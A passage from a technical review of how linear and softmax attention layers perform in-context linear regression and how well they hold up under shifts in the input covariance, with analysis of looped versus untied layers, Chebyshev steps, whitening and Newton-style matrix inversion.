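for some ζ between 0 and 1. The inequality means that in every direction the test variance is between ζ and 2 − ζ times the training variance. For long training prompts, the squared error is then at most about (1 − ζ)^(2L), times a factor that depends on the sizes of x_q and w. With ζ = 0.5 the window runs from half to one and a half times the training variance, and four loops reduce the bound to 0.4% of that factor.

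The window can approach 2 but not include it, which matches the threshold in the residual formula. In the rotation example, it covers angles up to 28 degrees. So the theorem establishes robustness to moderate changes in covariance, and a better analysis could not extend it to inputs twice as large.

The theory also requires very long training prompts. For ten-dimensional inputs and two loops, the global-minimum theorem requires more than 650 million examples per prompt. Far shorter prompts seem to be enough in experiments. With five-dimensional inputs, Gatmiry and colleagues found that the trained preconditioner came close to the identity even when prompts had fewer than five examples.

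The researchers also trained looped models on ten-dimensional inputs with identity covariance and tested them on a different covariance. The loss was higher than on inputs with the training covariance but still small. Models trained with only two or five loops kept improving with more loops at test time, on both kinds of input. This is good evidence that the weights contain a reusable gradient step, since a procedure tuned to exactly five passes would not be expected to improve on the sixth. According to the residual formula, extra loops would increase the loss on a covariance outside the window.

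### No finite stack works at every scale

Training a deep model on varied covariances could produce more conservative preconditioners. However, the kind of function a stack of linear attention layers computes still limits robustness in a way that no training can remove.

As in the one-layer scaling argument, multiplying a prompt's labelled inputs and their labels by c leaves the correct answer unchanged. But it multiplies S by c², and each layer can multiply by S once more. After L layers, the prediction is a polynomial in c² of degree at most L. It has no constant term, because at c = 0 the labelled examples are all zero, so the prediction is too.

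For two layers with A = I and a long prompt whose inputs are drawn from an isotropic distribution with variance 1 and then scaled by c, the prediction is 2c² − c⁴ times the correct answer. It is correct at c = 1, zero at c ≈ 1.41, and −8 times the correct answer at c = 2.

The correct answer doesn't change with the scale c, but a polynomial in c without a constant term can't equal the same non-zero number at every c. A finite stack of layers can therefore be approximately right only over a limited range of scales, and beyond that range its prediction eventually grows without bound. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the polynomial for layers with separate key and query weights, where the output also has degree at most L in S.

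*On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning*, the source of the one-layer scaling lemma in the previous section, uses the same argument to derive a lower bound on depth. Suppose the eigenvalues of every prompt's covariance lie between α and β. The largest possible condition number κ of a prompt's covariance is then β/α. Different prompts' eigenvalues can fall in different parts of this range, so the model needs depth even when each prompt's eigenvalues are all equal, if their size varies between prompts.

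To be accurate on the whole range, the polynomial must equal 0 at 0 and stay close to one constant between α and β. Gatmiry and colleagues use a classical fact about Chebyshev polynomials to show that this takes a degree of order √(β/α). With too few layers to reach that degree, any choice of weights gives a prediction that is wrong by a constant fraction on some prompt in the range. The bound also holds for attention with ReLU in place of softmax, because multiplying a score by a positive number multiplies its ReLU by the same number.

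This bound applies to the restricted form of attention used so far, in which layers update the labels but not the inputs. If a layer can also update the inputs, its output is cubic in what it receives, and L layers can produce a polynomial of degree 3^L. The lower bound then falls to order log(β/α), and a version of Newton's method for matrix inversion attains it.

### Choosing the steps

The square-root bound is achievable. The construction of Gatmiry and colleagues gives every layer a preconditioner that is a multiple of the identity, but a different multiple for each layer. The multiples are 1/θ_1, ..., 1/θ_L, where the θ's are the roots of the degree-L Chebyshev polynomial after stretching it to fit the range from α to β. A direction with variance λ then keeps a fraction

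(1 − λ/θ_1)(1 − λ/θ_2) ... (1 − λ/θ_L)

of its error, which is as small as a product of this kind can be in the worst case.

For input variances from 1 to 9 and two layers, θ is 7.83 in one layer and 2.17 in the other. The worst error is 47% of w, compared with 64% if both layers use the best common step, 1/5. The error is lower because the two steps compensate for each other. For inputs of variance 9, the step of 1/2.17 alone multiplies the error by −3.1, and the final error is small only because the other layer removes most of it.

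A looped model has to use one step size, or at least one matrix, in every pass. It can still cover the whole range, but Gatmiry and colleagues need a number of loops of order β/α instead of √(β/α). The table shows how many layers bring the worst error in the estimate of w below 1%:

| Range of variances β/α | One step size, repeated | Chebyshev steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 23 | 9 |
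| 100 | 231 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 2,303 | 84 |

A range of 100 in variance is only a factor of ten in the size of the inputs.

### One layer for each training covariance

The Chebyshev weights show what separate layers can do, but training selects weights only for low training loss. Gatmiry and colleagues construct a training distribution for which a global minimum of that loss performs terribly on other distributions.

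The distribution contains L covariances, each with probability 1/L. One is βI, and the others have small eigenvalues, between α and 2α. An L-layer model can store the inverse of one training covariance in each layer. On any training prompt, one layer then removes the whole error and the later layers leave it at zero, so the training loss for long prompts is exactly zero.

If the test covariance lies in the gap, with all its eigenvalues above 8α and somewhat below β, the L − 1 layers designed for small variances all overshoot. Each multiplies the error by at least 3, and so the squared error by at least 9. The last layer removes only part of this error, so the loss still grows as 9^(L−1).

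An example with three layers and a single direction shows the effect. Suppose the training variances are 1, 2 and 20. The untied layers (those with separate weights) store 1, 1/2 and 1/20. A looped model trained on the same variances, with equal weight on the relative error at each, settles on a step of about 0.08 for all three passes. The entries below are relative squared errors on long prompts:

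| Test variance | Untied layers | Looped, 3 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (in training) | 0 | 0.61 |
| 2 (in training) | 0 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 324 | 0.0001 |
| 15 | 518 | 0.0001 |
| 20 (in training) | 0 | 0.04 |

The untied model appears to fit perfectly in training, but its error in the middle of the training range is hundreds of times that of the zero predictor. The looped model fits the training variances poorly but never does worse than the zero predictor between them. Running the looped model for thirty passes would reduce its worst error over the whole range to about 0.3%.

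Gatmiry and colleagues describe the failure as a response to an exponentially small change in the distribution. The change can be this small because the covariances that cause the damage can be very improbable, even though they aren't close to the training covariances. With five layers, the overshooting layers multiply the squared error by at least 6,561, so even very rare prompts from the gap can dominate the average loss.

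### Why sharing weights helps

Gatmiry and colleagues prove a positive result for looped models when the training distribution is "right-spread-out", meaning that in every direction, the variance is close to the maximum β with at least some minimum probability. The training distribution in the counterexample also meets this condition because it includes βI. So the theorem for looped models and the failure of untied ones can apply to the same training data.

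The proof relies on the fact that overshooting raises the loss. A looped model with step 1/β would never increase the error in any direction, and the best weights must achieve a loss at least as low as that model's. If the step were much larger than 2/β in some direction, the error there would grow with every pass on high-variance prompts. Over many loops, this would raise the loss above that of the model with step 1/β. Training therefore keeps the step below roughly 2/β in every direction, which also keeps the error from growing when the variance is smaller.

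The conclusion holds for any test distribution whose covariance eigenvalues lie between α and slightly below β, and the required gap below β shrinks as the number of loops grows. The loss is small only if the number of loops is also large compared with β/α, because the small step size slows progress in low-variance directions.

This robustness covers new covariances within the range that training spanned. If the test variances go far enough beyond β, the looped model diverges as before. It has learned how large the training inputs can get, which is much less to memorise than the exact shape of their distribution but can still change at test time.

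Another theorem in the same paper shows that if the loss changes in only one direction with depth for every covariance, all the layers must have the same preconditioner. Conversely, the loss of a looped model, which reuses the same weights in every layer, becomes monotonic after enough loops, but it rises on covariances outside the model's safe range.

The leftover labels indicate which case applies. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that the prediction for the query is accurate once these leftovers are small enough, so a model can stop early on easy prompts. Leftovers that grow from one pass to the next are a sign of divergence, which can be detected without knowing the right answer.

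### Small experiments on looped and untied layers

Gatmiry and colleagues tested these predictions with d = 10 and 20 examples per prompt, using the restricted form of linear attention. Every covariance was a multiple of the identity, sI, so only the scale of the input distribution varied.

In one experiment, s was drawn uniformly between 1 and an upper limit of 2, 4 or 8, for both training and testing. Wider ranges needed more layers to reach a low loss, as the theory predicts. A looped model with L passes did about as well as a model with L separate layers, even on the widest range. So training didn't show the large advantage of Chebyshev steps seen in the table above, though the advantage would be modest for ranges this narrow.

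In the other experiment, training used only 2, 5 or 9 values of s, evenly spaced between 1 and 8. Test values lay within a window around each training value, whose half-width varied from 0 to 0.5. The looped model was more robust in all three cases, most clearly with two training values. With more values, its loss stopped depending on the width of the window.

These results support the theory's ranking of the two designs, but the shifts are mild. No test value was below 0.5 or above 8.5. With two training values, the windows never reached the middle of the gap, where the failure in the counterexample occurs. With nine values, the widest windows overlap and cover the whole range from 0.5 to 8.5. None of the tests changed the shape of the covariance or made the inputs much larger than in training.

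### Does training find the fragile solution?

Bordelon and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about separate layers. In the randomly rotated setting, they give each layer its own preconditioner, and gradient flow keeps each one a multiple of the identity, as it did for a single layer. If all the multiples start at zero, they stay equal throughout training, and the model behaves exactly like a looped one.

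When every preconditioner is a multiple of the identity, the order of the layers doesn't matter, so swapping two layers leaves the loss unchanged. By this symmetry, layers with equal weights receive equal gradients. In the simulations, the multiples stayed equal.

The two results are compatible because one establishes that a fragile minimum exists, while the other describes training from a particular starting point. The earlier two-eigenvalue example shows the difference. With eigenvalues 4 and 1 in random directions, the best single layer has an error of 0.55 on long prompts. Two equal layers reduce it to 0.24, and four equal layers to 0.03. Two unequal layers, with steps of 1/4 and 1, reduce it to zero because each removes the error for one eigenvalue, but training that starts with equal layers never reaches that solution.

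How much protection does the equal start give? A short calculation suggests that it is delicate. Take two layers with the same step m and change the steps to m + e and m − e. For a direction with variance λ, the fraction of the error that remains changes from

(1 − mλ)²  to  (1 − mλ)² − e²λ²

For small e this lowers the loss. Equal layers are therefore a saddle point whenever some error remains, and the same argument applies to any pair of layers in a deeper stack. Gradient flow keeps exactly equal layers equal but amplifies a small difference between them, and ordinary random initialisation always makes them differ.

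Peng and colleagues trained linear attention with separate key and query weights in each layer on randomly rotated covariances, and measured how quickly the loss fell with depth. In all seven combinations of input and task distributions, the loss fell faster than it could if every layer took the same step, but more slowly than with the best possible polynomial. So the trained layers had partly specialised.

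Specialised layers don't have to be as fragile as the constructed minimum. That counterexample depends on having as many layers as training covariances. When the training variances are spread continuously, there are no gaps where a model can make large errors without raising its training loss. Peng and colleagues didn't test their models on new covariances. In the window experiments, which did, the untied models were less robust after ordinary training, most clearly when there were only two training covariances. So the risk is real, but its size probably depends on how densely the training covariances fill their range.

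### How quickly depth pays off

For covariances with many different eigenvalues, Bordelon and colleagues derive a scaling law for depth. Suppose that the k-th largest eigenvalue of the input covariance falls off as k^(−a), and the variance of w along the same direction as k^(−b). With long prompts, random rotations and equal layers, the loss falls as

L^(−p),  with  p = (a + b − 1)/a

as long as a + b is greater than 1.

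The largest eigenvalue, λ_1, limits the step size to roughly 1/λ_1. After L layers of one step each, a direction with eigenvalue λ_k keeps about e^(−Lλ_k/λ_1) of its error. The model has therefore learned the directions with λ_k well above λ_1/L and almost nothing in the others. If λ_k is proportional to k^(−a) with a = 2, it learns about √L directions, or roughly ten with a hundred layers.

If w has equal variance in every direction (b = 0) and a = 2, then p = 0.5, and halving the loss takes four times as many layers. With b = 2, p is 1.5, and the same improvement takes only about 1.6 times as many, because the directions the model hasn't learned affect the labels less.

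The full law adds similar terms for training time, prompt length and width (the number of features a layer can carry). Adding layers stops helping once one of the other terms dominates. For a fixed amount of computation, the best depth grows as the width to the power a. Bordelon and colleagues also found that depth helped softmax attention models trained with Adam, although their theory covers only linear attention.

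Peng and colleagues show that if a model could choose any polynomial of degree L, the loss would fall as L^(−2p), so the model could reach the same loss as equal steps with only about the square root of the number of layers. Chebyshev steps bring the same saving for a fixed range of variances. With a = b = 2, the exponent is 1.5 for equal steps and 3 for free polynomials. The trained models had an exponent of 1.99.

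They also describe a task on which depth barely helps linear attention. The model has to find the two examples whose inputs are most similar in direction to the query and average their labels. The predictable part of that average is roughly proportional to x_qᵀΛ′w, which a single layer can already compute, so linear attention's loss levelled off after one or two layers. The remaining error depends on which examples are in the prompt. Softmax attention, which can concentrate on the two most similar examples, kept improving with depth.

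### Depth for a different reason

In the work described so far, depth helps because the model doesn't know the input covariance in advance and has to correct for it in repeated steps. Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, identify another benefit that doesn't involve the inputs. They keep the inputs at identity covariance, make the prompts very long and change the distribution of w. To compare models fairly, they fix the total number of values the attention layers can pass on, and either spread these over many layers or put them all in one.

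When w comes from a Gaussian distribution, the deep models have no advantage. Measuring one component of w gives information about the others, but the remaining uncertainty does not depend on the measured value, so the model can choose all its measurements in advance.

The other distribution is a binary tree, in which the sign of one component of w determines which component matters next. A deep model can measure a component in one layer and use its sign to select what to measure in the next. This selection requires MLP blocks between the attention layers. Trained models with both depth and MLPs had lower errors than any of the one-layer models, though they fell short of the strategy the theory describes.

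To check that the model selected its measurements this way, Raj and Reddy ran it on one prompt but replaced its measurements with those it had selected for another. The error rose sharply when the two task vectors belonged to distant branches of the tree and the replacement began in an early layer. This is direct evidence that a trained transformer can compute adaptively. But the evidence concerns the prior on w and gives no reason to expect robustness to a new input covariance.

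*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) proves a guarantee for classification with a looped softmax transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly. The layer is trained only on inputs from N(0, σ²I), but the guarantee covers test inputs from general log-concave distributions, including Gaussians with unequal variances. Each pass through the layer takes a normalised gradient step, which divides the gradient by its length, so larger inputs don't lead to larger steps.

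## Do softmax, whitening or matrix inversion inside the model restore robustness?

Softmax does not restore robustness. For Gaussian inputs and long prompts, a softmax head makes the same prediction as a linear one, with the training covariance still stored in its weights. Whitening the inputs or inverting their sample covariance works because both methods compute the inverse covariance from the prompt. But a network that inverts the matrix iteratively needs a step size or starting scale, and if that value stays fixed after training, the network still fails once the inputs are large enough.

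### What exponential weights do to a Gaussian

A softmax head predicts a weighted average of the labels. Let a = Aᵀx_q, so that example i has the score a·x_i and a weight proportional to exp(a·x_i). The labels are linear, so their weighted average is w times the weighted average of the inputs. In a long prompt, the latter tends to

E[x exp(a·x)] / E[exp(a·x)]

The density of N(0, Λ′) is proportional to exp(−½ xᵀΛ′⁻¹x). Multiplying it by exp(a·x) and completing the square gives the exponent

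−½ (x − Λ′a)ᵀ Λ′⁻¹ (x − Λ′a) + ½ aᵀΛ′a

The last term doesn't depend on x, so it cancels in the ratio. What remains is a Gaussian with the same covariance and mean Λ′a. The exponential weights have moved the cloud without changing its shape, and the head returns

w·Λ′a = x_qᵀ A Λ′ w

On a long prompt, the softmax head and linear attention make the same prediction. If A = Λ⁻¹, both predict x_qᵀΛ⁻¹Λ′w, so they have the same error as each other under every change of covariance.

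In *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*, Boursier and Boyer (2026) use this equivalence to extend the convergence theorem of Zhang and colleagues to softmax attention. From a similar initialisation, gradient flow on sufficiently long prompts brings the loss arbitrarily close to its lowest possible value, but they don't say how long the prompts must be. In their experiments with d = 5 and noisy labels, linear attention had lower error than softmax throughout, though the gap narrowed as prompts grew.

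Adding more softmax heads to a single layer doesn't help either. In *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning*, Barnfield, Sen and Sur (2026) study prompts whose inputs have covariance I + mmᵀ, where m changes from prompt to prompt and w is parallel to m. They prove that for any fixed weights and any finite number of softmax heads in one layer, the long-prompt prediction matches the best possible prediction with probability zero.

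The equivalence is looser for inputs that aren't Gaussian. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (Xu and Fang, 2026) considers elliptical distributions, which are stretched versions of a rotationally symmetric one. The weighted average is then a positive multiple of Λ′a, and the multiple depends on the query through aᵀΛ′a. The size of the prediction can change, but the average still points along Λ′a, so softmax doesn't undo the stretch.

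### How long is a long prompt?

The number of examples, M, can be far too small for the limit to apply. Exponential weights are largest for the examples with the highest scores, so the average effectively uses fewer than M examples. For Gaussian scores with variance s², the effective number is about M·exp(−s²).

He, Pan and colleagues (2025) report in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* that a single softmax head trained on inputs with identity covariance has A close to I/√d. For a typical query, this makes the score variance s² about 1, so 40 examples count as about 15. Doubling all the inputs multiplies s² by 16, and the prompt would then need almost nine million examples for each effective example. Xu and Fang prove an error bound proportional to tr(Λ′)/M, but it applies only when the score variance is at most 1.

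At ordinary prompt lengths, a softmax head given greatly enlarged inputs puts nearly all its weight on the example that aligns best with the query and returns a multiple of that example's label, instead of following the linear formula. With d = 5, 40 noiseless examples and the output weight that He and colleagues give for that prompt length, its relative squared error levels off at about 2.9 as the inputs grow. A linear layer's error grows without bound and is above 7,000 when the inputs are ten times larger. Softmax therefore limits the error, but the head still does worse than always predicting zero.

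### Normalisation and a shifted mean

Softmax does change what happens when the inputs have a non-zero mean μ. The same calculation gives a weighted average of μ + Λ′a, so the head predicts

w·μ + x_qᵀ A Λ′ w

Linear attention predicts x_qᵀA(Λ′ + μμᵀ)w, so the input mean μ acts like a large extra variance. In softmax attention, the weights add up to one, so the mean only adds the average label, w·μ, to the prediction.

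In the earlier example, with d = 10 and a mean of 4 in every coordinate, the linear layer's long-prompt error was about 4.1 million. A softmax head with A = I has an error of 160, the expected square of w·μ, compared with 170 for the zero predictor.

A second head can remove the rest of the error. If one head uses A and the other uses −A, the average label cancels when their outputs are subtracted, and half the difference is x_qᵀAΛ′w. With Λ′ = I and A = I, this equals the correct answer, x_qᵀw, for any mean.

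Softmax layers can learn this arrangement from random initialisation. He et al. trained them with d = 5 and 40 examples per prompt. With two heads, the score weights settled near 0.13 and −0.13 and the output weights near 3.5 and −3.5. The exponential is nearly linear for such small scores, so the two heads together take one gradient step on inputs from which the prompt's average has been subtracted. The step size is twice the product of a head's score and output weights, or 0.89, close to the theoretical optimum of 0.88. Models with three and four heads learned the same predictor, and all the multi-head models beat a single head.

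The exponential in softmax isn't essential. Other functions with a similar linear approximation near zero, such as 1 + tanh(x), gave the same pattern of weights, with step sizes between 0.88 and 1.01, as long as the layer still divided by the sum.

Softmax's normalisation also adjusts to the number of examples. Softmax models trained on 40-example prompts kept improving as prompts grew to 100 examples, while the error of linear attention rose beyond 40. That linear model always divided by 40, so an 80-example prompt doubled its estimate of w. Dividing by the actual number of examples in the prompt, M, as Zhang and colleagues do, avoids the problem.

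None of this removes the training covariance from the weights. When He and colleagues trained on correlated inputs, the learned score matrix was fixed in both heads and was closer to Γ⁻¹, which includes corrections for prompt length and noise, than to Λ⁻¹.

### Attention temperature

In the Gaussian calculation, an attention temperature of τ replaces a with a/τ, so the long-prompt prediction becomes x_qᵀAΛ′w/τ. If the inputs are doubled, τ = 4 restores the correct prediction. It also returns the score variance to its training value, so the effective number of examples recovers too.

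To find the best temperature τ for shorter prompts, Demir and Doğan replace the softmax with its first-order approximation. Example i then has an attention weight of 1/M plus a term proportional to its score minus the average score. They set the layer's weights by a formula that imitates ridge regression on the training distribution, instead of training the layer. They derive an error of the form p/τ² − q/τ + r, which is smallest at τ = 2p/q.

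Suppose that training used identity covariance, the test inputs have variance v in every direction, the entries of w have variance u and the label noise has variance σ². The best temperature is then approximately

τ = v + (vd + σ²/u)/M

The first term corrects the scale, and the rest is the usual shrinkage for short prompts. Dividing A = I by this τ gives almost exactly the preconditioner that training on the new variance would have produced.

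With d = 20, 40 noiseless examples, A = I and v = 3, the formula gives τ = 4.5, which reduces the relative error from 8.7 to 0.34. On very long prompts, the error falls from 4 to 0. In simulations with d = 50, Demir and Doğan found that a layer with shifted inputs again matched the best ridge estimator when they used the best temperature. Using the best temperature also helped a GPT-2 model on inputs with three times the training variance.

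Someone still has to choose τ, but this doesn't require knowing w. Demir and Doğan suggest a rule of thumb that uses only the scores. It divides the average squared score between two different examples by the average score of an example with itself. For isotropic inputs and A = I, the ratio is v²d/(vd) = v, as required.

For the 90-degree rotation from diag(4, 1) to diag(1, 4), the rule gives τ = 3.8, close to the best single correction factor. As before, that factor leaves w almost unlearned along one direction. To correct both directions, the model needs a matrix computed from the prompt.

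### Whitening the prompt

Whitening supplies that matrix. It replaces every input in the prompt, including the query, with

x̃ = S^(−1/2) x

where S^(−1/2) is the inverse of the symmetric square root of S. The sample covariance of the new inputs is S^(−1/2) S S^(−1/2) = I, whatever the original covariance was. The labels are still linear, because

w·x = (S^(1/2) w)·x̃

The task vector has become w̃ = S^(1/2)w. A covariate shift has therefore turned into a task shift, which a linear layer handles well.

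One plain gradient step from zero now gives the estimate b̃, the average of y_i x̃_i, which equals S^(−1/2)b. The prediction is

x̃_q·b̃ = x_qᵀ S^(−1/2) S^(−1/2) b = x_qᵀ S⁻¹ b

and this is exactly the OLS prediction. The argument needs S to be invertible, which for Gaussian inputs with an invertible covariance means M ≥ d.

The hand-worked prompt had inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1), labels 2 and 1, and the query (3, 2). Whitening turns the inputs into (1.26, −0.63) and (0.63, 1.26), which are perpendicular, and the query into (2.53, 1.90). The query's inner products with the two examples change from 3 and 5 to 2 and 4. Linear attention then predicts (2·2 + 4·1)/2 = 4, which is the correct label. Without whitening, it predicted 5.5.

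A layer trained on whitened, noiseless prompts would learn A = I with no shrinkage, since S̃ is the identity in every prompt. A layer already trained on long prompts with covariance Λ needs a different transformation, x̂ = Λ^(1/2)S^(−1/2)x. This gives the inputs covariance Λ, matching the layer's training, and its prediction is again OLS.

Whitening does the hard part of least squares before attention begins, by computing an inverse from the prompt. Its success shows that attention lacks only this inverse and can do the rest without any change. It doesn't show that an ordinary transformer computes such an inverse.

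### What whitening costs

When the number of examples M is less than d, S has no inverse. Replacing the inverse with the pseudo-inverse, which inverts S only in directions where the inputs vary, gives the shortest w that fits the examples. For isotropic inputs, the resulting error is 1 − M/d times that of the zero predictor, or half with ten examples in 20 dimensions.

With slightly more than d examples, S is invertible but may have very small eigenvalues, so inverting it can greatly amplify label noise. For Gaussian inputs, noise of variance σ² adds an expected error of σ²d/(M − d − 1) to the predictions. The table compares this error with that of a layer with a fixed A, trained separately for each prompt length and tested without covariate shift. The values are for d = 20, identity covariance and σ² = 1, and exclude noise in the query's label.

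| Examples | Whitening plus one step | Fixed preconditioner |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 20 | 10 |
| 40 | 1.05 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.43 |

At 22 examples, whitening is no better than always predicting zero, and ridge regression would do better. By 40 examples, the order has reversed. Whitening's error would stay at 1.05 under any invertible covariance, while the fixed preconditioner's error would grow without limit as the inputs became larger. The fixed preconditioner does better when the inputs are very small, because the labels are then mostly noise. If the inputs have variance 0.01 in every direction, the fixed preconditioner's error is about 0.2, the same as the zero predictor's.

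An ill-conditioned covariance makes the estimate of w less accurate along directions where the inputs vary little. A query from the same distribution has correspondingly small components in those directions, so its expected error doesn't depend on κ. A query from a different distribution may have large components there, so its error can grow with κ. Inverting S can also amplify rounding errors by a factor of about κ, so arithmetic with three decimal digits may leave no reliable digits when κ is 1,000.

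### Reshaping the inputs layer by layer

A network can approach whitening gradually. Von Oswald and colleagues described one such method, GD++, in the paper where they constructed a gradient step from linear attention. Each layer takes a gradient step on the labels and also replaces every input x with (I − γS)x, where γ is a learned number. They found that trained multi-layer models beat plain gradient descent and closely matched GD++.

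The second operation makes the input variances more equal across directions. It changes a variance of λ to λ(1 − γλ)². With γ = 0.5, variances of 1 and 0.25 become 0.25 and 0.19, so κ falls from 4 to 1.3. If the gradient step also has size γ, the residual labels are exactly w times the new inputs, so the next layer receives the same regression problem with better-conditioned inputs.

But γ is fixed after training. Doubling the inputs changes the two variances to 4 and 1, and the same layer turns them into 4 and 0.25. This raises κ from 4 to 16, so an operation meant to help makes the problem harder.

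Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* that Vladymyrov and colleagues later showed how a variant of gradient descent can implicitly approximate the inverse and converge about as fast as Newton's method.

### One Newton step

Newton's iteration computes an inverse using only multiplication and subtraction. For a single number s, it starts from a guess g at 1/s and replaces g with 2g − g²s. With s = 0.5 and g = 1, the guesses are 1, 1.5, 1.875 and 1.992, approaching the correct value of 2. Each step squares the relative error, 1 − gs, so it falls from 0.5 to 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.0039.

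The matrix version is the same. If G is the current guess at S⁻¹, the next guess is

G_new = 2G − GSG

and the residual R = I − GS becomes

I − 2GS + GSGS = (I − GS)² = R²

After k steps the residual is the starting one raised to the power 2^k, compared with the power k for gradient descent.

Fu and colleagues start from G = αS, which also makes the method work with the pseudo-inverse when there are fewer than d examples. In a direction with eigenvalue λ, the starting residual is 1 − αλ². Each step squares the residual, which shrinks it only if it lies strictly between −1 and 1, so α must be below 2/λ_max², where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of S. The paper sets α to exactly this limit. The residual in the direction with eigenvalue λ_max then starts at −1, becomes 1 after one step and stays there, so a working version needs a slightly smaller α.

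With α = 1/λ_max², these are the numbers of steps that bring the worst residual below 1%:

| κ | Gradient descent, best fixed step | Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 | 9 |
| 100 | 231 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 2,303 | 23 |

Newton's method squares the error at each step, so it makes slow progress at first, when the error is close to 1. The number of steps it needs grows with the logarithm of κ, compared with κ for gradient descent.

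Fast convergence doesn't guarantee robustness, though. Suppose a network has learned to start from G = I, which suits training inputs of variance 1. On inputs of variance 4, the starting residual is −3, and the next ones are 9, 81 and 6,561. The method diverges when the variance exceeds 2, the same threshold as for gradient descent, but it diverges much faster.

The remedy is to compute the starting scale from the prompt. Setting G = I/tr(S) always works for an invertible S, since the trace is at least as large as the largest eigenvalue. If the inputs grow by a factor of c, G shrinks by a factor of c² and the prediction doesn't change. This requires dividing by a quantity computed from the prompt, which a finite stack of purely linear attention layers cannot do.

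### Solving least squares inside a layer

The mesa-layer, which von Oswald and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an attention layer designed to solve a regression problem directly. It finds the ridge-regression fit from the keys to the values and applies that fit to the query. If the keys are the x_i, the values are the labels and the query is x_q, the output is

x_qᵀ (MS + Ω)⁻¹ M b

where Ω is a regulariser that keeps the inverse stable. As M grows, Ω matters less, and the output tends to w·x_q for any invertible test covariance. The weights don't need to contain Λ⁻¹.

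*MesaNet* (2025) computes the product of the inverse and the query by conjugate gradient, a standard iterative solver. At each step the solver calculates how far to move from the data in front of it. In the hand-worked prompt with Ω = 0, it first moves along the query (3, 2), by the distance

x_q·x_q / (x_qᵀ S x_q) = 13/17

This step gives a prediction of 4.21, and the next one gives exactly 4. In exact arithmetic, the solver needs at most d steps. If all the inputs were three times larger, the distance would shrink accordingly, and there would be no learned step size that could be wrong.

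The regulariser brings back some dependence on scale. With M = 40, a sample variance of 1 in every direction and Ω = I, the layer recovers 98% of w. Doubling the inputs raises this to 99%, while shrinking them to a tenth lowers it to 29%. But with noiseless labels, the layer never overshoots, so its error cannot exceed that of the zero predictor.

During training, *MesaNet* computes gradients as if the solver had reached an accurate answer. The paper suggests training the network to work with fewer solver steps, so that users could choose how much computation to use for each prompt. It also speculates that the layer might do well on continuous data, where adapting to the context matters more than memory.

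### What has training been shown to find?

The mesa-layer has the matrix inverse built into its architecture. Fu and colleagues also constructed by hand a transformer that performs k Newton steps in k layers, with a fixed number of extra layers for setup and for reading out the answer, which proves that suitable weights exist.

Their evidence about training comes from a separate experiment on GPT-2-style models. They fitted a new output layer to each intermediate layer and compared its predictions with those of known algorithms. Each middle layer made about as much progress as three Newton steps, and some matched hundreds of gradient descent steps. Ill-conditioned inputs hardly slowed this progress. These results are evidence against the models running plain gradient descent at one step per layer, but weaker evidence for Newton's method, since other fast solvers could produce similar predictions.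 The training and test prompts also came from the same distribution, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models take their starting scale from the prompt.

Barnfield and colleagues prove that training can find a whitening procedure. In their model, a stack of linear layers builds a transformed version F of the labelled inputs X. Each layer uses F for the attention queries and X for the keys and values, and adds some of X back in:

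F_new = F + α(X − SF)

With a suitable α, this converges from F = 0 to S⁻¹X. A final attention layer then uses F in place of the inputs and predicts x_qᵀS⁻¹b. In the simplest version, α is the only trained parameter. The researchers prove that, on very long prompts, gradient flow finds a suitable α and the prediction becomes optimal as the number of layers grows. In experiments, models with many more trained parameters also learned to whiten each prompt.

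However, these prompts all came from the training distribution, and the learned α depends on that distribution. If ‖m‖² ranges from 1 to 7, the variance along m ranges from 2 to 8, and α tends to 2/(2 + 8) = 0.2. This step size minimizes the worst-case error on that range, and each layer removes at least 40% of the error along m. But at a variance of 12, each layer multiplies the error by −1.4, so adding layers makes the prediction worse. The model does compute S⁻¹ from the prompt, but it uses a step size fitted to the range of variances in training.

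Demir and Doğan tested their method under changed input covariances, but the attention layer they analyse uses weights set by a formula, and the correction comes from outside the layer.

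## How do full transformers behave under the same shifts?

Full transformers, which have softmax attention, many layers and MLP blocks, tolerate moderate changes in input covariance that would make a single linear self-attention layer do worse than always predicting zero. They fail when the change is large, and on noiseless prompts with at least d examples they don't reach zero error, but OLS does. Training on varied covariances widens the range of shifts they tolerate.

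Most of the evidence comes from networks with 12 layers, 8 attention heads and internal vectors of 256 numbers, trained for about 500,000 steps. Garg and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, Hill and colleagues, and Naim and colleagues all used this design. Where their conclusions differ, the cause is more likely to be their tests than their models.

### Larger and smaller inputs

Garg and colleagues reported the failure about a year before the theorem for the linear layer appeared. They trained a transformer on 20-dimensional inputs from N(0, I), then multiplied every input in the test prompts, including the query, by a constant. The table shows the transformer's errors on 40-example prompts. The last column shows the errors calculated from the earlier formula for a linear layer trained and tested on prompts of the same length.

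| Input scale | Transformer, reported error | Zero predictor | Transformer, relative error | Linear layer, relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 2.7 | 0.86 |
| 1/2 | 0.013 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.0006 | 1 | 0.0006 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.043 | 4 | 0.01 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 9 | 0.06 | 42 |

The relative errors in the table are correct only if Garg and colleagues divided the squared error by d alone, as in their definition, when they changed the scale. If they also divided by the square of the scale, the reported errors are already relative, and the transformer beats the zero predictor in every row.

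The transformer predicts far better than the linear layer on enlarged inputs. Doubling the inputs raises its relative error from 0.06% to between 1% and 4%, but its predictions are still usable.

The transformer's error on shrunken inputs is surprising. When the inputs shrink, a linear layer and gradient descent with a fixed step size only underestimate, so neither does worse than the zero predictor. On the first reading of the numbers, the transformer's error at a scale of 1/3 is almost three times the zero predictor's, so the transformer can't simply be taking steps that are too short. Small labels don't explain the error either, because the model stayed accurate when Garg and colleagues shrank the task vector by the same factor.

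### A skewed cloud and a flat one

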